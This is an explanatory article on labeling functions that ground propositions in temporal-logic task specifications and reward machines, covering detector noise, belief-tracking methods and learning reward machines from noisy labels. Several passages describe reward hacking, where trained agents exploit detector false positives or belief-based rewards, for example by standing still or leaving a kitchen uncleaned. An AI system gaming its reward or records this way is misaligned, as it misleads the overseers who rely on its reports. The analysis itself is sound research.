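# Grounding atomic propositions: labeling functions for formal task specifications

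## What a labeling function does and how it can fail

A labeling function connects the terms of a formal task specification to the environment in which a robot or software agent acts. Engineers use formal specifications when a task has steps that must come in order, or conditions that must hold throughout, and they want a meaning exact enough for a computer to check. A specification is a formula or a small state machine over atomic propositions, which are basic true-or-false statements such as "the agent is at the door". Logic defines how the propositions combine, but not when each one is true. A distance sensor, code that looks up coordinates, or a neural network that processes camera images has to determine that at every step. Connecting a proposition's symbol to the situations in which it is true is called grounding.

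The subject draws on robot planning and reinforcement learning. In robot planning, an algorithm computes a controller in advance from a model of the environment. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually has no such model and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trying actions and collecting a numerical reward. For a long time, researchers in both fields took the labeling function for granted.

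### From sensor reading to reward

In the task "get the key, then open the door, never touch lava", an agent walks on a grid and receives an image of it at each step. The task has three propositions, key, door and lava, and each is true when the agent stands on the matching cell. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention for a similar task, in which the agent must reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order while avoiding lava. The labeling function maps each image to a label, which is the set of propositions true at that step. The label is {key} on the key's cell and the empty set on bare floor. The labels of a whole episode (one attempt at the task), in order, form a trace.

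Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for statements about traces. "Eventually key" is true of a trace if key appears in at least one of its labels. "Always not lava" is true if lava appears in none of them. "p until q" requires q to become true at some step and p to hold at every step before that. With "until" the whole task fits on one line:

(not lava) until (key and ((not lava) until door))

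Standard LTL describes infinite traces, and a version called LTLf covers finite ones. The difference hardly matters for this formula, because once the agent has reached the key and then the door without touching lava, the formula is satisfied regardless of what happens later.

A reinforcement learner needs rewards rather than formulas, and a reward machine supplies them. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a simple version as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ over a set of propositions P. U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the starting state, and F is a set of terminal states that end the episode. The function δᵤ maps the current machine state and label to the next machine state, and δᵣ maps the same pair to a numerical reward. For the key task, U contains "no key" (the start) and "has key", while F contains "done" and "failed". Lava sends the machine to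 "failed" from either state in U. The label {key} moves it from "no key" to "has key", and {door} moves it from "has key" to "done" with a reward of 1. Any other label leaves the machine in its current state and gives no reward.

| Step | What the agent does | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crosses bare floor | {} | no key | 0 |
| 2 | Steps onto the key's cell | {key} | has key | 0 |
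| 3 | Crosses bare floor | {} | has key | 0 |
| 4 | Steps onto the door's cell | {door} | done | 1 |

In this grid the door opens with or without the key, so only the machine state distinguishes a correct visit to the door from a premature one. If the labeling function mistakes a yellow tile for the key at step 1, the machine moves to "has key". The agent then walks straight to the door and collects the full reward without touching the key.

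Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume the Markov property, which means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The key task breaks this assumption because the same step onto the door's cell earns 1 or nothing depending on what came before. Adding the machine state to the environment state restores the property. When the agent takes action a in environment state s and arrives in state s', the labeling function L: S × A × S → 2^P gives the set of propositions that hold for this transition. If the machine was in state u, its next state is δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s')) and the reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s')). Both depend only on u and the current transition, so the pair (s, u) carries all the history that matters. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the task over such pairs is an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. Because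 the machine has finitely many states, it cannot represent a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has visited a cell.

L appears in both expressions. If a faulty labeling function replaces L, the calculation still produces rewards, but they may be the rewards for a different task.

### The true labeling function and its substitute

The function L in these definitions is an ideal that maps what happens in the environment to the propositions that really hold. A working system has a detector instead, meaning whatever sensor, program or model stands in for L. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, build their framework on this distinction and call the substitute an "abstraction model". Unlike L, it works from what the agent has observed rather than from the environment's state, and it may be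 wrong.

Two rates describe a detector's basic performance on each proposition. The true positive rate is how often it reports the proposition when the proposition holds, and the false positive rate is how often it reports the proposition when the proposition does not hold. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) use these rates to model a noisy labeling function and treat errors on different propositions as independent.

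Even an accurate sensor can give unreliable labels when the event it detects is rare. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, using a grid of 108 cells with two coffee machines and a coffee sensor that is right 99 percent of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When the sensor fires, the probability that the agent is at a coffee machine is only about 65 percent, because the 106 cells without coffee also produce false alarms. For a single key in a grid of that size, the same calculation gives about 48 percent, so an agent that treats every key signal as fact will be wrong about half the time. Instead, the agent can keep a machine-state belief, which is a probability distribution over the reward machine's states, and update it with each uncertain label.

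### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure is random error. The key sensor sometimes gives a wrong reading for reasons unrelated to the task. A better sensor, or several readings in a row, will reduce the problem.

More readings do not help when the agent's observations don't determine whether the proposition is true. Suppose the agent sees only what is in front of it and backs onto a cell. The cell either holds lava or doesn't, but no image the agent has received shows which, so even a perfect classifier could only output a probability. Researchers call this condition partial observability and model it with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Li and colleagues have a theorem that distinguishes it from ordinary noise. If the agent trains on correct rewards, withholding the true labels from it does not change the best policy when it sees the full state of the environment,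 but can when it sees only part of the state.

A detector can also accurately detect the wrong condition. A programmer might define "key" as "the agent is on the cell where the key started". This definition is easy to code and correct in every early test, but it fails once something moves the key. Accuracy figures will not show the mistake if the test labels come from the same definition. Learned groundings can have a similar problem, called a reasoning shortcut, in which a wrong assignment of meanings is still consistent with every reward seen in training.

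The remaining failure comes from the learning process. A policy trained to maximize reward will move toward any state where the detector's output produces reward, even if that output is wrong. Suppose the detector always labels the yellow tile as the key, and the tile appears in 1 percent of the steps in the test data, so the engineers record a false positive rate of about 1 percent. If the tile is closer than the key, the trained policy goes to it in every episode, and the detector is now wrong in every episode. The error rate depends on which situations the agent gets into, and training changes those. Raising the measured reward without achieving the intended task is called reward hacking, and researchers have seen it in a robot trained with a learned success detector. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that writing the reward as a machine does not prevent this. The benefit they claim is a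 more convenient way to specify tasks that extend over time.

### How temporal operators magnify errors

Even a low false positive rate per step can make a false success likely over many steps. A single false report of the key satisfies the formula "eventually key". Suppose an agent never goes near the key, and the detector has a false positive rate of 1 percent per step, with independent errors at different steps. Over 100 steps, the probability that the system records a key the agent never touched is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Over 300 steps, it is about 95 percent. Keeping this probability to 1 percent over 100 steps would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step.

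False negatives affect "eventually key" differently. They do not accumulate with the length of the episode, because the detector can miss the key only while the agent is on it. With a true positive rate of 90 percent, the detector misses the key on one reading in ten, and three independent readings on the same cell all miss it one time in a thousand. False negatives therefore mostly cause delay, since the agent has to stay a little longer or come back.

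"Always not lava" is the negation of "eventually lava", so the same arithmetic applies, but a false positive now records a violation rather than a success. False positives again accumulate, and an agent that takes 100 safe steps has a 63 percent chance of a recorded violation. During training, this ends good episodes as failures. It also penalizes slowness, because an agent that finishes in 20 steps avoids a false alarm 82 percent of the time, and the quick route may well run along the edge of the lava. A false negative hides a real violation, which has little effect on the speed of learning if it is rare but matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the record. The phrasing of the condition also matters. If the rule is "always on safe floor" instead, one missed detection of safe floor breaks it, so false negatives accumulate.

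In the calculation above, any one error changes the machine's state. Real machines often tolerate some errors, as Nodari and Cerutti (2023) found in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten agents in each of two grid worlds with perfect labels and hand-written reward machines, then tested them with noisy labels. At each step, with a fixed probability, the noise deleted or replaced one proposition in the label. In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button to make a cookie appear in one of two rooms, then has to find and eat it. In SymbolWorld, a symbol shown at the start, sometimes with an arrow, indicates what the agent has to collect and in which room.

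| Chance that a label is altered | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |

A successful CookieWorld episode takes about 36 steps, so at 10 percent noise nearly every episode contains at least one altered label, yet most succeed. A wrong label does no harm if the machine has no transition for it in its current state. Failures were rarer in SymbolWorld but more serious. If noise alters the very first reading of the instruction, the machine enters the branch for a different symbol, and the agent then competently carries out the wrong task even if there is no further noise. The authors note that the low failure rate reflects how precisely timed such an error has to be, but the noise here was random, and an adversary could choose the timing.

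The 63 percent figure also depends on the detector's errors being independent. If something fixed in the scene causes the error, a hundred readings of the same cell provide no more evidence than one. An agent that combines them as if they were independent will become confident of something false.

### What the labels are for

How much a failure matters depends on how the system uses the label. At run time, the agent uses labels to track its progress, such as whether to look for the key or head for the door. Random error and partial observability do the most damage here, because a wrong machine state persists until a later label corrects it. A badly defined proposition does less damage if the reward comes from a correct source. Li and colleagues prove that in their setting, where training rewards are correct, swapping one detector for another leaves the optimal behavior unchanged, because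 the policy also has the full history of observations. This result applies only to the optimal policy. The policies that training produces rely on the detector, and a poor one can cause serious errors.

When labels determine the reward, the ranking is nearly reversed. Wrong definitions and exploitable errors become the main danger, because the policy will optimize for them and no other signal corrects it. Random error that is equally likely everywhere mostly makes learning slower and noisier, since it gives the agent no particular place to seek out. The agent can still exploit it by waiting. Under the 1 percent detector, an agent rewarded for "eventually key" collects its reward in 63 percent of 100-step episodes by standing still. In a simulator, partial observability need not affect the reward, because the programmer can compute labels from internal variables that the agent never sees.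 On a physical robot, the reward often has to come from cameras, in which case two behaviors that look the same on camera earn the same reward.

The third use is checking, either by monitoring the traces of a finished system or by proving in advance that it will satisfy its specification. All four failures matter here, and high average accuracy offers little protection against them, because a claim such as "never touches lava" covers every step of every episode. Monitoring a policy with the detector that computed its training reward adds another problem. Training has selected the policy for satisfying that detector, so a clean record from it is poor evidence that the agent did the task. As for proofs, algorithms can build a robot controller from a temporal logic specification with a guarantee that it is correct, but Johnson and Kress-Gazit (2011), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Correctness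 of High-Level Robot Behavior with Sensor Error*, point out that the guarantee assumes perfect sensors and actuators. They drop the assumption of perfect sensing and calculate the probability that the controller still satisfies the specification. This probability is below one and depends on the sensor's error rates.

### From perfect labels to imperfect ones

Researchers in robot planning were the first to loosen the assumption. In *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011) describe earlier work, including their own, in which the robot always knows its state exactly and each region has a fixed set of true propositions. They pointed out that a parking space may be taken when the robot gets there, or a road may be blocked. In their model, each proposition holds at each region with a known probability, independently of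 the others, and the robot finds out on arrival whether it holds. They still assumed that the robot's reading on arrival was correct, so the only uncertainty was about the environment.

When Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018, they kept the earlier assumption that event detectors are perfect. In a later, fuller account, they acknowledge that such detectors are "unrealistic in many real world problems" and list two then unsolved problems: how to choose the machine's next state when a detector fails with some probability, and how to learn a machine and its labeling function together.

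Later work took up both questions. Li and colleagues' framework deals with acting under uncertain labels. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, trained one model to learn the machine and the grounding together from images and rewards, although they had to tell it the correct number of symbols. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also treats the machine and the grounding as unknown. However, Parac and colleagues observe that most methods for learning reward machines still rely on an oracle that detects events perfectly. Parac and Ardon note that people still have to engineer the labeling function by hand for each environment, often using internal state that a real-world system could not access. They replace the hand-built function with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and can judge whether a described event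 is visible. They estimated its error rate by comparing its answers with true labels.

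## Acting on unreliable propositions in a gold mine, at a traffic light and in a kitchen

A robot with a forward-facing camera cannot see the traffic light when it backs through an intersection. If its task includes the proposition "the robot ran a red light", the reward still depends on whether that proposition is true. Li and colleagues trained agents with reward machines on four simulated tasks in which the policy had to act without the true labels. Some of the agents learned to reverse through red lights, and others waited outside a dirty kitchen until it was marked as clean in their own records. Earlier work on reward machines under partial observability had avoided this problem by using only propositions that the agent could check for itself.

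### Propositions the agent can always check

*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) uses reward machines as memory for agents that see only part of their environment. The main example is the cookie task from the noise tests described earlier, where the cookie appears in either the blue room or the green room. The agent sees only the room it is in. The propositions cover which room that is, whether it contains a cookie, and whether the agent has just pressed the button or eaten a cookie. The agent's observations and last action determine whether each proposition is true, so the labeling function is L: O × A × O → 2^P, with observations O in place of environment states.

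A machine with a single state can give the right reward for this task, 1 for each cookie, but it gives the agent no memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues prefer a machine that gives the same reward but has four states: "no cookie", "cookie in the blue or green room", "cookie in the green room" and "cookie in the blue room". Pressing the button moves the machine from "no cookie" to "cookie in the blue or green room". If the agent then looks into the blue room and finds nothing, the machine moves to "cookie in the green room". The hallway looks the same whatever has happened, but the machine state now shows the agent where to go from there.

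They call a machine perfect if its state xₜ and the current observation predict what comes next as well as the whole history does:

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, xₜ, aₜ)

With a perfect machine, the best policy that uses only the current observation and the machine state is also the best policy for the full problem. To find such a machine from recorded episodes, Toro Icarte and colleagues search for one whose states narrow down which labels can come next. In the state "cookie in the blue room", for example, the agent cannot find a cookie in the green room. The search takes into account which labels are possible, but not how likely they are. If a button switches off a force that usually pushes the agent backwards, pressing it changes the odds of reaching the cookie but makes nothing newly possible, so the search may miss that the button matters.

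In three test environments, agents with learned machines did far better than four standard algorithms. Three of those algorithms had memory in the form of a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step. The comparison gave the standard algorithms an advantage, because they also received the labels and their best runs were plotted against the new method's median run.

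The approach requires labels that the agent can always determine with certainty. The machine represents uncertainty about the cookie's location with the state "cookie in the blue or green room", and no proposition refers to a room that the agent can't see. Some rules change meaning when their propositions are limited to what the agent observes. "Never cross on red" would become "never see a red light while crossing", and a robot could comply by always reversing through the intersection so that it doesn't see the light. The rule is about the light's actual color, so the proposition has to depend on the state of the environment even when the robot can't observe it.

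Toro Icarte and colleagues also wrote that it was "unclear" how to handle noise in the detectors, although Parac and colleagues have since learned machines from noisy traces. Nodari and Cerutti tested the effect of noise in versions of Toro Icarte and colleagues' environments, using a standard algorithm that treats every label as correct. At their highest noise level, where each label had an even chance of being altered, success in the cookie task fell to 45 percent. Their agents had trained on perfect labels and had no opportunity to adapt to bad ones, whereas Li and colleagues trained theirs with the unreliable detector in place.

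### Hiding the true labels from the policy

Li and colleagues define a setting with four parts, ⟨E, R, L, M⟩. E is a partially observable environment with states S, observations O and actions A, but no rewards of its own. R is a reward machine with states U. L is the true labeling function, which determines the rewards. M is the detector, a function M: H → Z from the set H of possible histories to a set Z of outputs. A history hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ) lists everything the agent has observed and done up to step t. An output can be almost anything, including a set of propositions, probabilities for propositions, or probabilities for the reward machine's states.

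The policy π(aₜ | hₜ, z₁, …, zₜ) chooses an action based on the history and the detector's outputs so far. During training, it learns from true rewards, which the simulator computes with L. After training, it runs without L or the rewards.

Li and colleagues first prove that this problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. The probability of moving from one pair to another is

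P'((s', u') | (s, u), a) = P(s' | s, a) if δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s')) = u', and 0 otherwise.

The environment's dynamics are unchanged, and the reward machine transitions according to the true label. The agent receives only the observation generated from s', so u' is hidden from it, as is any other unobserved part of the state. In principle, any POMDP algorithm can therefore solve the task, even one that ignores the reward machine's structure.

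This construction does not use M, which fits the second theorem's result that changing the detector leaves optimal behavior unchanged. The proof is that a policy with a different detector can compute the first detector's outputs from the history, so a good detector makes the information in the history easier to use without adding to it.

By the third theorem, true labels can add information, but only under partial observability, since an agent that sees the full state can in principle work them out. Li and colleagues show how much difference the labels can make using an environment with two states, s⁰ and s¹. The environment starts in one of them, chosen by a fair coin flip, and stays there for the whole episode. The agent always receives the same observation. It has two actions, a⁰ and a¹, and earns a reward of 1 at each step where its action matches the state. The proposition A is true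 in s⁰ and false in s¹.

Without labels, the agent has to guess and averages half a point per step. If it sees the true label after each action, it knows the state from the second step onward and can match it every time. Over 100 steps, the expected total is 50 without labels and 99.5 with them. The example works only if the policy cannot see its own rewards, because a single reward would also reveal the state. This fits the intended use, since the true rewards are unavailable after training.

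### Three ways to track the machine state

Learning an optimal policy from whole histories is slow, so Li and colleagues use a separate inference module to turn the detector's outputs into a belief ũₜ about the machine state. The policy chooses its action from the history and that belief. They compare three inference modules and illustrate them with a robot in a small gold mine.

The mine is a four-by-four grid in which the robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot in the bottom-left corner. All four cells in the right-hand column contain gold, and two cells in the second column contain iron pyrite, which is worthless but looks the same to the robot. The robot always knows its position. Its detector gives each gold cell a probability of 0.8 of containing gold, the two pyrite cells 0.6 and 0.3, and every other cell 0. The reward machine starts in "no gold" and moves to "has gold" when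 the robot digs up real gold. The episode ends when the robot reaches the depot, with a reward of 1 if the machine is in "has gold" and 0 if it is in "no gold".

The simplest module, called Naive, treats the detector's best guess as fact. It keeps a single estimated machine state ûₜ and updates it as if the detector were the true labeling function:

ûₜ = δᵤ(ûₜ₋₁, M(hₜ))

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector classifies every cell correctly except the pyrite cell rated 0.6. One dig there changes the estimate to "has gold" for the rest of the episode.

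Independent Belief Updating, or IBU, keeps probabilities instead. Here the detector gives each possible label σ a probability M(hₜ)[σ], and the new belief in machine state u is

ũₜ[u] = Σ ũₜ₋₁[u'] · M(hₜ)[σ] · 1[δᵤ(u', σ) = u],

where the sum runs over all previous machine states u' and all labels σ, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. For each combination of a previous state and a label, the formula multiplies their probabilities and adds the product to the state that the machine would enter. Parac and Ardon use a related update that also takes in the detector's true and false positive rates.

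IBU overestimates the probability that the robot has gold when it digs more than once in the same cell. Suppose the robot digs in the cell rated 0.3. The belief in "has gold" rises from 0 to 0.3. After a second dig there, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and after k digs it gives 1 − 0.7^k, which is 0.83 after five digs and 0.97 after ten. The formula treats each dig as an independent 30 percent chance of gold, but the cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so every dig there has the same result. Given what the robot knows, the probability should stay at 0.3 however often it digs.

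The formula can also rank the robot's options wrongly. Two digs in the pyrite cell rated 0.6 produce a belief of 0.84, higher than the 0.8 from one dig in a cell with real gold.

In a small grid, updating the belief only the first time the robot digs in each cell fixes the problem. Li and colleagues note that earlier methods for small, enumerable environments used this type of solution. It is much harder to apply to camera images, because two images can show the same object without being identical, and a program would have to identify which detector errors have a common cause.

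In Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM), the detector predicts the machine state directly. It is a function M: H → ΔU, where ΔU is the set of probability distributions over machine states, and its output is the belief, ũₜ = M(hₜ). The detector can be a recurrent neural network trained on recorded histories paired with the true machine states. Because the network's training target is the machine state, it can learn that a second dig in the same cell changes nothing. For the mine, Li and colleagues implemented TDM as IBU with the first-dig rule instead of training a network. The robot can then raise its belief only by digging somewhere new. Digging in two of the cells rated 0.8 brings the belief to 0.96.

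### What an ideal detector cannot fix

The mine's detector was wrong about some cells, so failures there could be due to the detector or the inference module. To separate the two, Li and colleagues ask whether a module would work with the best possible detector. They call a module consistent if some detector would let it always produce the correct belief, Pr(uₜ | hₜ), which is the probability of each machine state given everything the agent has observed and done.

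If the agent sees the full state, Naive, IBU and TDM are all consistent, because the ideal detector outputs the true labels (or, for TDM, the true machine state). Under partial observability, only TDM is consistent in general, because its detector can be any function from histories to beliefs, and the correct belief is such a function.

Naive fails because it can't represent uncertainty. In the earlier two-state environment, the reward machine starts in u⁰ and moves permanently to u¹ if A holds. The environment is equally likely to be in either state, and the observations give no information about which. The correct belief in u¹ is therefore one half, but Naive can only assign it 0 or 1.

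The only change in the counterexample for IBU is that the observation at each step reveals the environment's state with probability one half and is otherwise uninformative. Suppose the agent gets an uninformative observation and then one that reveals s¹. After the first, it should give u¹ a probability of one half. After the second, it knows that the environment has been in s¹ from the start, so A never held and the machine must still be in u⁰. But IBU has already assigned half the probability to u¹, and the machine has no transition out of u¹, so that half stays there whatever the detector outputs next.

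This fault differs from double counting, which a detector designed for IBU could prevent by reporting its uncertainty once and "nothing new" afterwards. No detector can make IBU undo a transition that later evidence rules out. Agents often learn only later what happened at an earlier step, for instance when a robot opens the kitchen door and sees unwashed dishes.

Consistency is also a weak guarantee. In the gold mine, Naive and IBU are both consistent because the robot sees the full state, but both fail with the robot's actual detector.

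### Four tasks and what the agents did

Li and colleagues tested the methods in the mine and in three larger environments:

- In Traffic Light, an agent in a grid world drives through an intersection to collect a package and then returns home, earning 1 for each stage. It can drive forwards or backwards, wait, or make a U-turn, and its camera faces forwards only. If it runs a red light, the penalty comes when it gets home.
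- In Kitchen, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house and has to make sure that the dishes, the stove and the trash are taken care of before it leaves. Each chore has an independent one-third chance of being done already, but the robot can't see which ones are done until it enters the kitchen. It earns 1 for leaving the house with every chore done, and pays 0.05 for opening the kitchen door and for each chore it performs.
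- In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car receives the name of one of 18 colors. It has to touch the pillar of that color, avoid the other pillars, and then enter a portal.

They recorded 2,000 episodes of a random policy in each of Traffic Light (103,000 steps), Kitchen (397,000) and Colour Matching (3.7 million), together with the true labels and machine states. They trained a detector for each inference module on the same data. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they kept training the detectors on data from the learning agent, to check that partial observability remained a problem even with virtually unlimited data. They ran each method eight times and compared it with an "oracle" agent that had the true labels and a memory-only agent that used no reward machine. In the larger environments, the memory-only agent was a recurrent neural network.

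In all four environments, TDM learned about as quickly as the oracle and ended at a similar level, while the memory-only agent made little progress. That gap probably overstates the advantage of TDM's design, because the memory-only agent learned from rewards alone, whereas in the larger environments TDM's detectors had thousands of episodes labelled with true machine states. Naive and IBU are a fairer comparison because they had data equivalent to TDM's, and their results depended on the task.

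| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine | Digs up pyrite and goes straight to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several cells, then goes to the depot |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Faces the light and waits for green | Faces the light and waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders outside the kitchen and never does the chores | Enters and does the chores |
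| Colour Matching | Learns to do the task | Learns to do the task | Learns to do the task |

At the traffic light, the Naive agent benefits from reversing into the intersection without seeing the light. The chance that the light is red tends to be below 50 percent, so the best single guess is that the agent committed no violation. Naive records that guess as a fact each time, and reversing is quicker than turning to face the light and waiting. With IBU, a reverse crossing leaves some probability on the machine state for a violation, and the agent learned to avoid such crossings. Crossings are also brief, so double counting has little time to build up.

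In the kitchen, double counting builds up while the robot is outside. A good detector assigns each chore a probability of one third of being done, which is correct at every step. IBU treats each step as a new chance that the chore has been done, so after t steps its probability for a given chore is 1 − (2/3)^t. After ten steps that is 98 percent for each chore and about 95 percent for all three, although the true probability that all three were done from the start is 1 in 27, or about 4 percent. According to Li and colleagues, this overestimate leaves the agent with no incentive to go in.

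Naive succeeds in the kitchen partly by luck. It rounds the one-third chance that a chore is already done down to "not done". This is wrong for any chore that was done at the start, but the error sends the robot into the kitchen, where it can see what is left to do. If the chance were two thirds, Naive would round up, and the robot would start each episode with every chore recorded as done.

In Colour Matching, the policies compensated for weak inference modules. When Li and colleagues scored the beliefs on episodes from a random policy, only TDM modelled the machine state effectively. The detectors' uncertainty was highest when the car was near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched. A trained car can drive closer, where the uncertainty is low. Training can therefore lead an agent either toward or away from situations where its detector is unreliable.

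In an earlier workshop paper, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested how much detector error the methods could tolerate in a similar mine. They increased the error gradually from zero, in one pattern spread fairly evenly over the grid and in another concentrated in a single cell without gold. Thresholding, which is essentially the Naive method, performed well until an error was large enough to put any cell on the wrong side of 50 percent. The detector's average accuracy therefore matters less for thresholding than whether it misclassifies any cell the agent might visit. IBU performed poorly overall, usually because the agent dug repeatedly in the same square. IBU with the first-dig rule was much more robust, although its detector was just as inaccurate.

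### Correct rewards, wrong records

All of these agents learned from true rewards. The Naive driver received the real penalty when it reversed through a red light, and the robot outside the kitchen received nothing for chores it hadn't done. Detector errors corrupted the agents' record of their progress but not their rewards. The agents' mistakes are therefore not reward hacking, since they did not raise the reward received.

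An optimal policy would have succeeded despite these bad records. In the mine, the gold is always in the same cells, so an ideal learner would eventually learn by trial and error to dig once in the right-hand column and go to the depot, without needing the detector. The trained policies relied on the belief instead.

The reward schedules may have made the errors harder to unlearn. In Traffic Light, the penalty comes only when the agent gets home. By then, a Naive agent's machine state doesn't record the violation, so the same recorded situation is sometimes followed by a penalty and sometimes not. The policy would have to use its memory to connect the penalty to a much earlier crossing. In Kitchen, a robot that opens the door and does only some of the chores loses reward, so during early training it does better by staying out.

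If the same belief had determined the rewards, training would not have penalized these behaviors. Under IBU, a robot rewarded in proportion to its belief that the kitchen was clean would receive about 0.95 for waiting ten steps and leaving the house without cleaning anything. With true rewards, it receives nothing unless all three chores were already done.

Training requires true rewards, which are hard to obtain outside a simulator. Someone has to determine, for every training episode, whether the metal was gold or what color the light was when the robot could not see it. On a real street, that might take a second camera pointed at the light. Li and colleagues suggest training without true rewards as future work.

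### The cost of TDM, and a test with GPT-4o

The main limitation of TDM, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that its detector is specific to one task, because it predicts the states of a particular reward machine. If the delivery agent later has to collect two packages instead of one, the machine has different states, and the detector needs new training data even though the propositions are the same. A detector for individual propositions can in principle serve any machine that uses the same propositions, as Li and colleagues pointed out in 2022.

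Some transitions in a reward machine may also occur so rarely that the training data contains few examples of them. Li and colleagues warn that deploying TDM in such cases could lead to poor outcomes. In Colour Matching, they made better use of a limited dataset by having the network predict the individual propositions first and then combine those predictions with the history of observations. Each recorded step then provided training labels for the propositions as well as for the machine state.

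Naive and IBU need only a detector for propositions, so they can use a general-purpose model without training it on the task. Li and colleagues tried this in Traffic Light with GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024. They drew the grid as a color image, with the agent as a red triangle, and asked GPT-4o to name the color of the triangle's cell. They used the answers as detector outputs for Naive and IBU, then scored the resulting machine-state beliefs on 100 test episodes from a random policy. GPT-4o did nearly as well as a detector trained on true labels, and much better than a neural network with random weights.

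The test was easy for a vision model because the images were clean computer drawings and the researchers had already reduced the propositions to a question about a single color. They also did not train a policy with GPT-4o as its detector. A random policy does not favor situations that the model mislabels, so good scores on its episodes do not show how accurate the labels would be once an agent had learned to act on them.

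A more accurate vision model would not remove the main difficulty in Traffic Light either, because the image does not show the color of the light when the agent reverses into the intersection. Naive would still record "no violation", as it did with the trained detector.

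## Learning the task itself from noisy event labels

Li and colleagues gave every agent the correct reward machine. When an agent has to infer the machine from its own episodes, wrong labels can also lead it to learn the wrong task.

OfficeWorld, a common test environment for reward machines, is a grid of 12 by 9 cells. In its coffee task, the agent has to visit a coffee machine and then the office without stepping on a decoration. Suppose the agent has sensors for all the propositions but no description of the task, and finds out only whether each episode ended in success, failure or neither. In one episode it walks straight to the office, and nothing happens. In another it gets coffee first, but the sensor misses the coffee, and the agent succeeds when it reaches the office. Both traces contain only {office} but have different outcomes, so no reward machine can fit both. If the sensor had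 also falsely reported mail during the second episode, a machine could fit both traces, but its task would be "get the mail, then go to the office".

Most earlier methods look for a machine that fits every trace, so sensor errors either prevent them from finding one or end up in the machine. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Probabilistic Induction of Reward Machines (Prob-IRM), which can leave some traces unexplained. In 2026, Parać and colleagues extended it to continuous environments by training the policy as a neural network instead of a table.

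### What one detection is worth

Prob-IRM first turns each sensor reading into a probability. It needs the sensor's sensitivity (its true positive rate), its specificity (how often it reports nothing when the event is absent) and the event's prior probability, which is how often the event occurs at all. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(event | detection) = sensitivity × prior / [sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior)]

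Suppose an event has a prior of 0.02, and the sensor has 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. After one detection, the probability of the event is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049), or about 0.28. In 10,000 steps, the sensor detects 190 of the 200 events but also produces 490 false alarms in the other 9,800 steps. A system that treats every detection as true will therefore be wrong in about 72 percent of those cases. A system that accepts only propositions with a probability above 0.5 will never record the event from a single reading, even when it occurs, whereas Prob-IRM keeps the probability of 0.28 rather than converting it to true or false.

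The result depends heavily on the prior, which Parac and colleagues estimate from how common each proposition is in the environment. A trained agent heads for the coffee machine, so it encounters coffee more often than coffee's frequency on the map would suggest. If it encountered coffee on one step in ten, the same detection would imply a 0.68 probability that coffee was present, and an agent still using the old prior would underestimate that probability.

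The noise levels in the experiments are also probabilities that a detection is correct, not raw sensor accuracies. Parać and colleagues set sensitivity and specificity to make this probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5, because the raw figures mean little without the prior. With two coffee machines in 108 cells, a level of 0.8 requires a sensor that is right about 99.5 percent of the time, and 0.5 requires one that is right about 98 percent of the time, so the 95 percent sensor in the example is noisier than both.

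### Turning uncertain traces into examples

ILASP, the system that learns the machine, uses inductive logic programming, searching for a set of logical rules that fits given examples. The examples must be definite traces, so Prob-IRM samples ten of them from each recorded episode. At each step, it includes each proposition with the probability the sensor model gives it. It then deletes empty labels and merges consecutive repeats.

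Suppose the agent completes the coffee task, and the event labels have a probability of 0.8 for coffee and 1 for the office. About eight of the ten draws will be "coffee, then office", and about two will be "office" alone. Because the episode succeeded, all ten become examples that the machine should accept. Draws from failed episodes become examples that it should reject. The machine should neither accept nor reject draws from unfinished episodes or from the opening parts of finished ones.

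Prob-IRM merges identical examples and gives each a penalty that a machine incurs if it gets the example wrong:

penalty = (k + 0.25 k′) / n

Here k is the number of identical draws, and n is the number of examples with the same outcome. The two draws without coffee therefore have a quarter of the weight of the eight with coffee. Dividing by n keeps a common outcome from dominating. An untrained agent steps on decorations much more often than it delivers coffee. In a test without this correction, the first machine learned only to avoid decorations.

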